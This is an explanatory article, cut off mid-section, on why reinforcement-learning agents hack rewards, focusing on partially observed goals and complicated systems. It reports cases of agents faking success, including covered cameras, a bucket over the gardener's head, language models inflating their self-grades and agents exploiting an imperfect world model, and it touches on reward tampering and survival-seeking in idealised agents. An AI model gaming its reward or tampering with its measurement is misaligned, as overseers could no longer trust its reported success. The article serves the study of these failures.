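# Why agents exploit reward functions: partially observed goals and complicated systems as causes of reward hacking

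## What is reward hacking, and what are its suspected causes?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number rating the result, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Developers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and video games, and they now use it to train the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

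Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, illustrate reward hacking with a student who copies a classmate's homework to get a reward that the teacher meant for learning. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list more terms that are close in meaning, including reward gaming and reward overoptimization.

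### Agents, rewards and proxies

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and everything outside it is its environment. At each step, the agent receives some information about its situation and takes an action, and the environment gives it a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses actions. An episode is one complete run, such as one game, and the return is the total reward over the episode.

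The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. If it collects five cans and needs one rescue, its return is 2. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return. In long tasks, designers often also discount later rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which makes a reward of 1 after 15 steps count as 0.86.

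In reinforcement learning, the reward defines the goal, so a badly chosen reward gives the agent the wrong goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game, which is why *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding the program only for winning.

Outside games, designers often can't follow that advice. The true reward, the number that would measure exactly what they want, is usually unavailable, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable substitute. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some current examples. User ratings are proxies for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves correctly) is a proxy for working code. For language models, Wang and colleagues sort proxies by whether the score comes from an evaluator, which is a person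 or another AI model whose judgement supplies the reward, or a verifier, which is a program such as a test suite or a mathematics checker.

All of these proxies discard information. A verifier that checks only the final answer, for example, may give the same score to a valid proof and to a fabricated argument with the same answer. Discarding information or getting the numbers wrong does not necessarily cause harm. A proxy that always gave exactly double the true reward would still guide an agent correctly. Under the definition that Wang and colleagues use, the problem starts when the proxy ranks outcomes in a different order from the true reward.

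Reward hacking, then, is getting a high proxy reward in a way that serves the true reward badly, and an exploit is a particular behaviour that does so. (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes this precise by calling two rewards hackable when some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.)

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways in which machine learning systems might cause accidents, gives the standard illustration. It describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that could earn proxy reward without making the office any cleaner. If its designers reward it for seeing no messes, it could switch off its camera or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it could make messes in order to clean them. If the reward depends on people pointing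 out new messes, it could hide whenever people are around.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects. A robot that knocks over a vase on the shortest path to a mess has still done its job, though it damaged something the reward ignored, whereas a robot that turns off its camera so it can't see the mess has left the job undone. Reward hacking concerns the task itself, although the two problems can overlap in practice.

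Krakovna and colleagues attribute reward hacking to how the task is specified, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The same search for high reward also produces welcome surprises. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with a move that proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. That move was not a hack, because it served the designers' goal of winning at Go. Whether a surprising solution counts as an exploit therefore depends on what the designers intended, and Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell from the behaviour alone.

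### States and observations

One suspected cause of reward hacking is the difference between the actual state of the world and what an agent can observe of it. Two standard models define this difference precisely.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, not on earlier history. The agent always knows which state it is in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe such an agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

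In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation that depends on the world's state and may be incomplete or wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and places on different floors can look alike. The robot cannot choose well from its latest observation alone, so it has to combine that observation with what it has seen and done before.

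In the usual notation, s is the state, o the observation, a the action, and R(s,a) the reward for taking action a in state s.

An MDP is a POMDP in which the observation o is the full state s. For the cleaning robot, s includes every stain in every room, and o is the picture from its camera.

The reward in a POMDP is still R(s,a), which depends on the real state s, even though the agent sees only an observation o. Someone writing a formal model can specify the reward for every state, but no instrument in a real office can measure s to determine how clean the building is. The reward used to train the robot has to come from a camera, a person or some other source with a limited view. Amodei and colleagues note that most modern reinforcement learning systems are built on the assumption that the agent experiences reward directly, even if it observes the rest of its environment only partially.

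### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues list six ways in which the problem can occur:

- Partially observed goals: the task is to bring the world into some state, the agent can confirm that state only through imperfect perception, and designers often have to fall back on a reward that is "a partial or imperfect measure" of success.
- Complicated systems: just as bugs become likelier as a program grows more complex, so does the probability that "there is a viable hack affecting the reward function" as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex.
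- Abstract rewards: a reward that refers to an abstract concept may need a learned model, such as a neural network, to recognise the concept, and certain inputs can fool such models.
- Goodhart's law: a measure that goes along with success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so under strong optimisation, as when a robot whose reward rises with its use of cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain.
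- Feedback loops: part of the objective can reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type and thereby makes them more popular still.
- Environmental embedding: some physical thing, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent that can act on that thing could tamper with it.

The causes on this list overlap. Amodei and colleagues treat feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, and the robot with its camera off could go under Goodhart's law as easily as under partially observed goals, because the number of visible messes tracks the number of real ones only while the camera is on. Environmental embedding also conflicts with a convention of the theory. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, because that computation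 defines the task. This separation is an assumption of the model, so the designer of a real machine has to enforce it.

Partially observed goals and complicated systems are separate causes of reward hacking. An incomplete view of the goal would be a problem even in a small system without bugs, because the fault is in what the reward measures. In a complicated system, the code can calculate the reward incorrectly even if the designers chose the right quantity to measure. Amodei and colleagues open their discussion with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets data spill into memory reserved for something else, in the code that calculates its reward. The agent gets a high score by exploiting the error, and nothing in the training signal marks this as a mistake.

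### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

More recently, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, sorts reward hacking into two broad categories by what needs fixing. In the first, the agent follows the scoring rules, but those rules don't capture the intended goal. The remedy is generally to change what the agent earns reward for. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent bypasses the challenge through a glitch or a missing constraint in the environment. Designers usually need to fix the bug or enforce a rule they had left unstated.

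Partially observed goals belong mostly on the reward side of this division and complicated systems mostly on the environment side, but the match is inexact. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the constraints of the environment specify the task together. In one of their cases, simulated hide-and-seek players escaped by running forever across an endless field. They class this as an environment flaw but concede that it could count as a reward flaw, because the researchers added both walls and a penalty for leaving the area. The cleaning robot has the same ambiguity. Designers who catch it covering up messes could subtract reward for covering things or install cameras that it cannot block, and the label for the same exploit would depend on which fix they chose. The division is therefore more useful for identifying what someone might change than for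 explaining why the exploit existed.

The older *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the problem differently. It separates reward gaming, in which the reward function wrongly gives a high score to undesired behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that determines the reward. It also claims that reward gaming can in principle be solved by improving the reward model, the learned model that assigns the reward. That is an optimistic position, and the broader argument of the 2016 paper bears on how far it holds.

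### Careless designers or general causes

Amodei and colleagues suggest that it is more fruitful to think of wrong objectives as "emerging from general causes" than to treat each case of reward hacking, such as the cleaning robot's, as a separate mistake by whoever wrote the reward. Their example of a general cause is partially observed goals, which make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. If they are right, a method that weakens one general cause could help across many unrelated tasks, whereas taking more care would only fix rewards case by case. Reward hacking would then be a subject for research as well as quality control.

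They offered this view tentatively. Their evidence was the spread of examples across very different fields, which is weak support by itself, because many careless designers would also produce many examples. They also granted that in the relatively simple systems of 2016 the problems might not occur, or that developers could correct them during development without much harm. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

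Later writers have mostly agreed with them. Krakovna and colleagues trace many failures to assumptions that designers didn't realize they were making, and expect more of these as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail. Dharna and colleagues say that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, although it is tempting to blame whoever designed the reward. The paper advises distrusting a new objective even after extensive experiments. These accounts are useful because they come from people who build such systems, but a collection of surprising anecdotes cannot show how often rewards fail.

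Wang and colleagues make the strongest claim, that reward hacking is inevitable. They argue that human aims such as truthfulness and safety have many dimensions and depend on context, while training needs something as simple as a single number. In their account, compressing the aims into that number creates blind spots, and strong optimisation pushes the policy into them. As the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This Proxy Compression Hypothesis organises many findings, but it is still a hypothesis, and its claim of inevitability is much stronger than the 2016 claim.

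If carelessness explains reward hacking, careful designers should mostly avoid it, and a round or two of repairs should usually end it. If the causes are general, exploits should also appear in the work of competent teams, and repairs should often leave other exploits behind. Even clear evidence against the carelessness view would not show that reward hacking is unavoidable, because general causes could still be manageable. The following sections test whether partially observed goals and complicated systems are general causes of reward hacking.

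## How does an incomplete view of the goal lead an agent to fake success?

The cleaning robot's goal is a clean office, but a program computes its reward from a camera picture that shows part of the office, for instance by checking that the picture contains no messes. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward.

The training algorithm receives the reward but never the state of the office, so it treats a mopped floor and a covered lens the same if both produce a picture without messes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) counts an event as a means to reward if the agent can cause it and it increases the reward that the agent observes. Mopping qualifies because it changes the office, which changes the picture, which changes the reward. Covering the lens also qualifies because it changes the picture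 directly, without changing the office.

The robot can learn to fake success without any concept of cheating. If it happens to cover the lens while trying out random actions, and a high reward follows, training makes it more likely to cover the lens again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simulated gardener that gets reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. The gardener can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues ask how it could know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. Either one would bring full reward at every later step, and they differ only in whether the plants are actually watered, which the reward doesn't measure directly.

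### The camera example in numbers

Suppose an episode has 10 steps and the office starts dirty. Cleaning takes 4 steps, after which the office stays clean. Covering the camera takes 1 step, and the cover stays on. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends with a clean office, and the proxy reward is 1 for each step that ends with no mess in the picture.

A robot that only cleans finishes at the end of step 4 and earns 1 for each of steps 4 to 10, so its proxy and true returns are both 7. A robot that only covers the camera has a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0. If it covers the camera and then cleans, its proxy return is still 10, and its true return is 6 because the office is clean from the end of step 5. The last column of the table subtracts 0.1 for every step of work.

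| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Proxy return less cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 7 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Cover the camera | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Cover the camera, then clean | 10 | 6 | 9.5 |

If effort carries no penalty, the two policies that cover the camera earn the same reward, so training gives the robot no reason to choose the one that leaves the office clean. Even the smallest penalty makes covering the camera without cleaning earn the most reward. A designer might include such a penalty for a good reason, like saving battery.

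Covering earns more than cleaning only because it collects reward during the steps when an honest robot is still working. If cleaning takes k steps (up to 10), an honest robot earns 11 − k and covering earns 10, so covering is ahead by k − 1. That lead is 0 for a one-step job, 3 for a 4-step job, and 7 for an 8-step job. If the job takes longer than the episode, honest work earns nothing while covering still earns 10. The incentive to cover is therefore greatest on hard tasks, and it is greater early in training, because a robot that hasn't yet learned to mop well takes longer to finish.

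A robot can also fake success without tampering with the camera. Suppose instead that the camera shows only half of the office and that each half takes 2 steps to clean. A robot that cleans the visible half and stops earns a proxy return of 9 and a true return of 0. A robot that also cleans the hidden half earns the same proxy return but a true return of 7, so any penalty for effort again favours stopping early.

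### How far the example generalises

These results depend on the numbers chosen, but Africa and Ting (2025) prove a more general result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

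In the model, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the observation. The agent can always take an action that manipulates the observation so that the reward is 1. Honest actions earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor of γ per step, manipulating at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. An agent that works honestly for one step earns at most r for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so it loses at least 1 − r compared with manipulating. If honest work earns at most 0.7 per step, the agent gives up at least 0.3 in reward at each honest step.

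The proof depends on the assumption that honest work never earns the maximum reward. This is reasonable for tasks like writing summaries, where some fault nearly always remains. It fails in the cleaning example once the office is clean, because the robot then earns 1 per step with the camera uncovered, and covering the camera gains only the reward it would have missed while cleaning. An agent therefore has little to gain from manipulation if it can do the task quickly and the measurement gives full reward for doing it. The proof also applies only to the best policy under the proxy, which a particular learner may never find.

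### Why a cap on the reward does not help

Amodei and colleagues consider capping the reward as one defence against reward hacking. A cap works against strategies with a small chance of an extreme payoff. If an agent used a programming error to give itself a reward of a million, a cap of 1 would remove nearly all of the gain.

They point out that a cap can't stop the robot from covering its camera. A covered camera earns 1 per step, the same as a clean office, so any cap that allows full reward for the clean office also allows it for the covered camera. They add that designers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. In the example, a cap of 7 on the total would cut the return from covering from 10 to 7, level with cleaning. After subtracting effort, covering would still lead, 6.9 to 6.6. Lowering the cap further would reduce both returns equally, so a cap can remove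 covering's lead in reward but can't put cleaning ahead.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied the same problem abstractly in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its own observations. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box. The box runs that program on the observation the world produces and gives the agent the result. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

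They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ in what they value. Three of them use the box:

- The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which arrives as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal as soon as possible, but it judges from its observations whether it has done so. It programs the box to show the observations that count as success.
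- The prediction-seeking agent values predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show a sequence that is easy to predict.

The agents don't know in advance that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau calculate how confident each must be that it does before using it. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent gives the box a probability p of existing and earns an average reward of r per step without it. Using the box earns more than p per step on average, while leaving it alone earns less than p × r + (1 − p), even assuming perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. With r at 0.7, the honest cleaning robot's average, that threshold is about 77%.

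The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence to use the box, because Ring and Orseau assume that its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If faking the goal takes 1 step and reaching it takes 4, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/8.

The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, does not consistently use the box. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the world from observations it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But this agent avoids the box only because it values information about the world. It would have no reason to clean an office unless cleaning taught it something, so its resistance to the box is of little use to designers who want an agent to do a particular task.

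The reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward alone and keep seeing everything else, whereas the other two users of the box have to replace their view of the world and so blind themselves, like the robot with the covered camera. This difference could matter for safety. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, such an agent may behave exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it keeps getting the maximum reward as long as it survives.

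These arguments concern ideal agents that nobody could build. In response to the delusion box, Hibbard proposed that an agent compute its utility from a model of the world instead of from raw observations. This approach requires an accurate model.

### Agents that altered their observations

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the tomato task for a million steps each. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep working, and a hidden score tracks how many plants are really watered. Both agents learned to use the bucket to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes, and earned high reward but a poor hidden score. The researchers had put the bucket there on purpose, so the result shows that standard algorithms will use a delusion box when they find one, but not how often real tasks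 contain one.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a text version of the task without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. This is weaker evidence because the prompts didn't describe the goal or the reward, so a gap between the scores could come from a model wandering onto the bucket without seeking it.

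Africa and Ting ran a cleaner test that varied only whether the agent controlled the measurement. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward on a summarization task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

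Only part of the inflation came from the reward. Self-grades on summarization exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so controlling the reward added about 0.37 to overconfidence that was already there. Mistral still got 0.75 accuracy on simple arithmetic while inflating its grades, much like the robot that covers the camera and then cleans anyway.

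Amodei and colleagues proposed looking for delusion boxes that arise naturally in rich environments, and the computer game NetHack contains one. In one NetHack task, an agent has to descend through a dungeon and find a character called the Oracle. The success check tests whether a nearby character *appears* to be the Oracle. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent that learned to kill a monster called a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. Other monsters then took on random appearances, and if the agent survived long enough beside one without attacking it, that monster might look like the Oracle and complete the task.

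According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, and the researchers discovered the trick only when they examined the agent's behaviour. Nobody had planted the hallucination as a test. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. The successful agent also received a reward based on a language model's judgements of progress in the game, and the researchers suspected that this helped it explore better.

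### The Pokémon agent that watched the flowers

An agent can also fake success by finding a part of the world where the measurement goes wrong. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, an adventure game in which the player travels from town to town. Whidden wanted the agent to explore, and used new screen images as a proxy for new places. The program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken images of earlier screens. If it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the collection.

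At first this worked well, and the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room. But once outdoors, it stayed in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers and characters walking around. Their random combinations kept producing screens that matched nothing in the collection, so the agent could earn reward more easily by watching them than by travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a screen to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

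Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably. Dharna and colleagues attribute this case to a reward for novelty combined with random animations and an agent that saw raw pixels. They doubt that a more abstract view of the game would fully solve the problem, since the agent might find another endless source of novelty there. Whidden could fix this case easily partly because the cause was visible on the screen. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose agent got as far as completing Cerulean City, still reports agents exploiting specific reward signals.

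### When real and fake success rise together

In the Pokémon case, the agent's lack of progress revealed the problem. Sometimes an imperfect measurement rewards both real and fake success, which is harder to notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates from eight camera frames whether the robot has succeeded. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed but opened the upper drawer further. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points.

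Robometer gave low scores to most failures, in which the robot achieved little. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, and Robometer scored it almost as highly as success. Training therefore shifted the robot from low-scoring failures towards both success and opening the wrong drawer. A developer who checked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. The difference carried over to a physical robot arm, tested 120 times under each condition. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

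The camera frames did show which drawer had opened, so the failure came from Robometer's interpretation as well as its limited view. The case therefore overlaps with abstract rewards, another cause on the 2016 list. To fix this, Luo and colleagues redrew the frames with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, then had Robometer score them again. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, close to the result from the simulator's own record.

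## Why not write a reward that allows for the incomplete view?

The robot that covered its camera earned full reward because the reward depended only on the latest picture. Designers could instead make the reward depend on everything the robot has done and observed. A picture without messes is good evidence of a clean office if the robot has spent an hour mopping, but it is no evidence if the robot has just covered the lens.

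Amodei and colleagues note that some reward function of the agent's actions and observations alone is always equivalent to the true objective, however partial the agent's view. They add that this reward is often "prohibitively hard to use in practice", and cite Kaelbling and colleagues for the theory.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The robot's history, h, is the list of its actions and observations so far. Its belief state gives the probability P(s|h) of each possible state of the world, s, given that history.

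To update the belief after an action a and a new observation o, a program needs two models. The transition model T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sensor model O(o|s′,a) gives the probability of observing o if the action has led to s′. The program first predicts the new state:

P(s′|h,a) = Σₛ T(s′|s,a) P(s|h)

It then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observation in that state, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

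P(s′|h,a,o) = O(o|s′,a) P(s′|h,a) / P(o|h,a)

Suppose a room has a predicted 30% chance of being clean. The camera never shows a mess in a clean room, but it misses a mess 20% of the time. The probability of a picture with no mess is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and such a picture raises the chance that the room is clean to 0.3/0.44, or about 68%. A picture that shows a mess lowers the chance to zero.

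### A reward that equals the true one on average

The belief-based reward for an action is the true reward averaged over the possible states, weighted by the belief:

r(h,a) = Σₛ P(s|h) R(s,a)

If the reward is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, a robot that is 68% sure the room is clean gets 0.68.

Every policy that chooses its actions from the history has the same expected return under r as under R. At each step t, such a policy picks the action aₜ using only the history hₜ and perhaps a random draw, so the hidden state can affect the choice only through the history. Knowing the action therefore adds nothing to what the history reveals about the state, so P(s|hₜ,aₜ) = P(s|hₜ). Among all the episodes that reach this history and this action, the average true reward is Σₛ P(s|hₜ) R(s,aₜ), which is r(hₜ,aₜ).

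By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. Here each combination of history and action is a group, so E[R(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[r(hₜ,aₜ)]. Summing both sides over time steps, with or without discounting, shows that the two rewards give the same expected return.

This holds for bad policies as well as for the best one, so the two rewards rank all policies identically, and no policy can score higher under r by doing worse under R. The proof assumes that the agent and the reward use the same history. If the robot had a sensor that the reward program couldn't read, its choice of action could carry information about the state that the reward didn't account for.

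### Why covering the camera stops paying

A correct belief can't rise on average just because the robot changes what it will observe. Weight each possible belief after the observation by the probability of that observation, and the total is the belief from before it:

Σₒ P(o|h,a) P(s|h,a,o) = P(s|h,a)

In the example, the robot has a 44% chance of forming a 68% belief that the room is clean and a 56% chance of forming a belief of zero, which averages 30%. With the lens covered, the picture shows no mess whether or not the room is clean, so the belief stays at 30%, and the robot can raise the average only by changing the room.

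The camera example rewards the state at the end of each step, so the reward uses the belief after that step's picture. A robot that only cleans earns 7, as before. A robot that only covers the lens earns 0, because it has done nothing that could have cleaned the office. Covering the lens and then cleaning earns 6, because the transition model predicts that 4 steps of cleaning will work, even though the robot can't see the result. All three figures match the true returns.

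Covering the lens looks even worse if cleaning sometimes fails. Suppose each 4-step clean works 90% of the time. A robot with a clear view can see a failure and clean again, so its expected return is 6.57. With the lens covered, it can only clean twice without looking, and its expected return is 5.58.

These results depend on averaging the reward over the agent's belief. Designers might prefer a simpler rule, such as giving a reward of 1 whenever the office is more likely clean than not. A robot that is 60% sure the office is clean then has a 40% chance of finding a mess and losing its reward if it looks through an accurate camera, but if it covers the lens, it stays 60% sure and collects 1 at every step. Giving a reward only when the task is clearly complete has the opposite effect. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, point out that such a rule can encourage an agent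 to produce evidence of how the task is going.

### What the reward costs

The designers need exact transition and sensor models and the correct probabilities for the starting state. They also need the whole history, because a cover placed on the lens in the morning changes what every picture means until someone removes it. A program can instead store the belief state, which summarizes everything in the history relevant to the present state, but the belief state can be enormous.

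An office of thirty rooms, each either clean or dirty, has 2³⁰ possible states, about 1.07 billion, and the belief state holds a probability for each. At 4 bytes per number, these probabilities take up about 4.3 gigabytes, and a direct update that considers every pair of states takes about 10¹⁸ multiplications per step. With fifty rooms, the probabilities would take up about 4.5 million gigabytes. If each room got dirty independently and each picture showed only one room, thirty separate probabilities would be enough. But people carry mud from room to room, so a program that treats the rooms as independent is using an approximate model.

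Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward that depends on the agent's history and needs no beliefs. If some fixed policy does the task reliably, designers can reward the agent only for as long as it has followed that policy exactly. In their small grid world, where the agent should gather diamonds, this means rewarding it for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. This reward works, but designers who already know the right policy could program it directly.

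A more practical option is to train a neural network to predict the agent's next observations and treat the network's internal state as the belief. This is one way to carry out Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a model of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function has to decode the internal state correctly. One network might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the network from one code to the other, an unchanged reward function would start to encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent could also earn reward by entering internal states that the reward function decodes incorrectly.

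### What the hardness results do and do not show

Planning with a partial view is provably hard. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that finding the best policy with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, and computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method. They also showed that an agent most likely couldn't carry out the best policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

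Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, for tasks with no fixed end, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* summarizes this result. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy even within a constant factor of the best.

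All of these results are about the agent's problem of finding a good policy when it already has an exact model. Computing the reward means finding the belief for one history that has already happened. With an explicit list of n states, each belief update takes about n² multiplications, which is fast for small n. It is slow for the thirty rooms because n doubles with every room. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes a similar effect in planning, where describing states through variables generally raises the difficulty exponentially. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, even working out the expected return of a given small policy is hard, but that calculation averages over all possible histories, and a reward needs only one.

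The belief-based reward does not make the problem harder. An agent with the same limited view would face the same search if it received the true reward, because every policy has the same return under both. If the search is too hard and the agent settles for a mediocre policy, it earns a mediocre reward, so these theorems give reason to expect poor cleaning but not fake cleaning. They also concern the worst cases, and many tasks, including the camera example, are easy.

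### A model without a rug

Inexact models are a more serious problem for the belief-based reward. Suppose the office has a rug that the designers' model leaves out. In the model, the floor is either clean or dirty, and an uncovered camera always shows a mess if there is one. The model also allows a 1% chance at each step that a mess disappears for some other reason, such as a colleague wiping it up.

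The robot sweeps the mess under the rug in 1 step, and the next picture is clear. Under the model, a dirty office never produces a clear picture, so the belief that the office is clean jumps to 100%. Honest cleaning still earns about 7, but the robot now earns 1 at each of the 10 steps, for a return of 10 and a true return of 0.

Allowing for occasional camera errors hardly helps. If the model assumed that the camera misses a mess once in a thousand pictures, the belief would be 91% after the first clear picture and above 99.9% after the second, and the return would still be about 9.9. This happens because the model treats the camera's errors as independent, so each new picture of the same rug counts as fresh evidence.

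The earlier result that observations can't raise a correct belief on average holds only if the average is taken with the right probabilities. The model assigns a 1% probability to a clear picture after sweeping, but in the real office the picture is clear every time. An agent that learns by trial and error learns from what really happens, so it will find that sweeping increases its reward.

Designers who think of the rug can add "mess under the rug" to the list of states, and sweeping mess there will then earn no reward. A learned model might not develop such a state by itself. Everitt and colleagues observe that training a network to predict observations does not encourage it to track a task's progress unless some possible future observation would reveal that progress. If nobody ever lifts the rug, a network can predict every picture perfectly without representing the mess.

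### The agent that stopped the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into the same problem in *World Models* with a learned model of a video game. In their task, based on *Doom*, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They then trained the agent entirely inside the network's predictions, with survival time as its score.

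In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Nothing like this is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the network only approximated the game, and that the agent's search led to situations unlike those in the training data, where the network's predictions were wrong. The agent also had access to the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to find.

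Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation harder to exploit by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent for 100 episodes in the real game.

| Temperature | Average survival in the simulation | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
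| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play in the real game lasts 210 steps on average, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so its score didn't come from a trick. At 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the simulation and beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. More randomness lowered the score again.

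The extra randomness helped because an agent can't rely on a precise sequence of errors in an unpredictable simulation. But Ha and Schmidhuber could choose the right temperature only because they could measure exactly how long the agent survived in the real game. The designers had no such measurement in the office, which is why they needed a belief-based reward.

### Why some reversal almost always exists

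*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a more careful choice of model could rule out such failures. It defines two transition models as exploitable if some policy π has a higher return than another policy π′ under one model but a lower return under the other. If one of the models is the real world, an agent that relies on the other can prefer a policy that does worse in the real world. This is the definition of hackable rewards, with transition models in place of reward functions.

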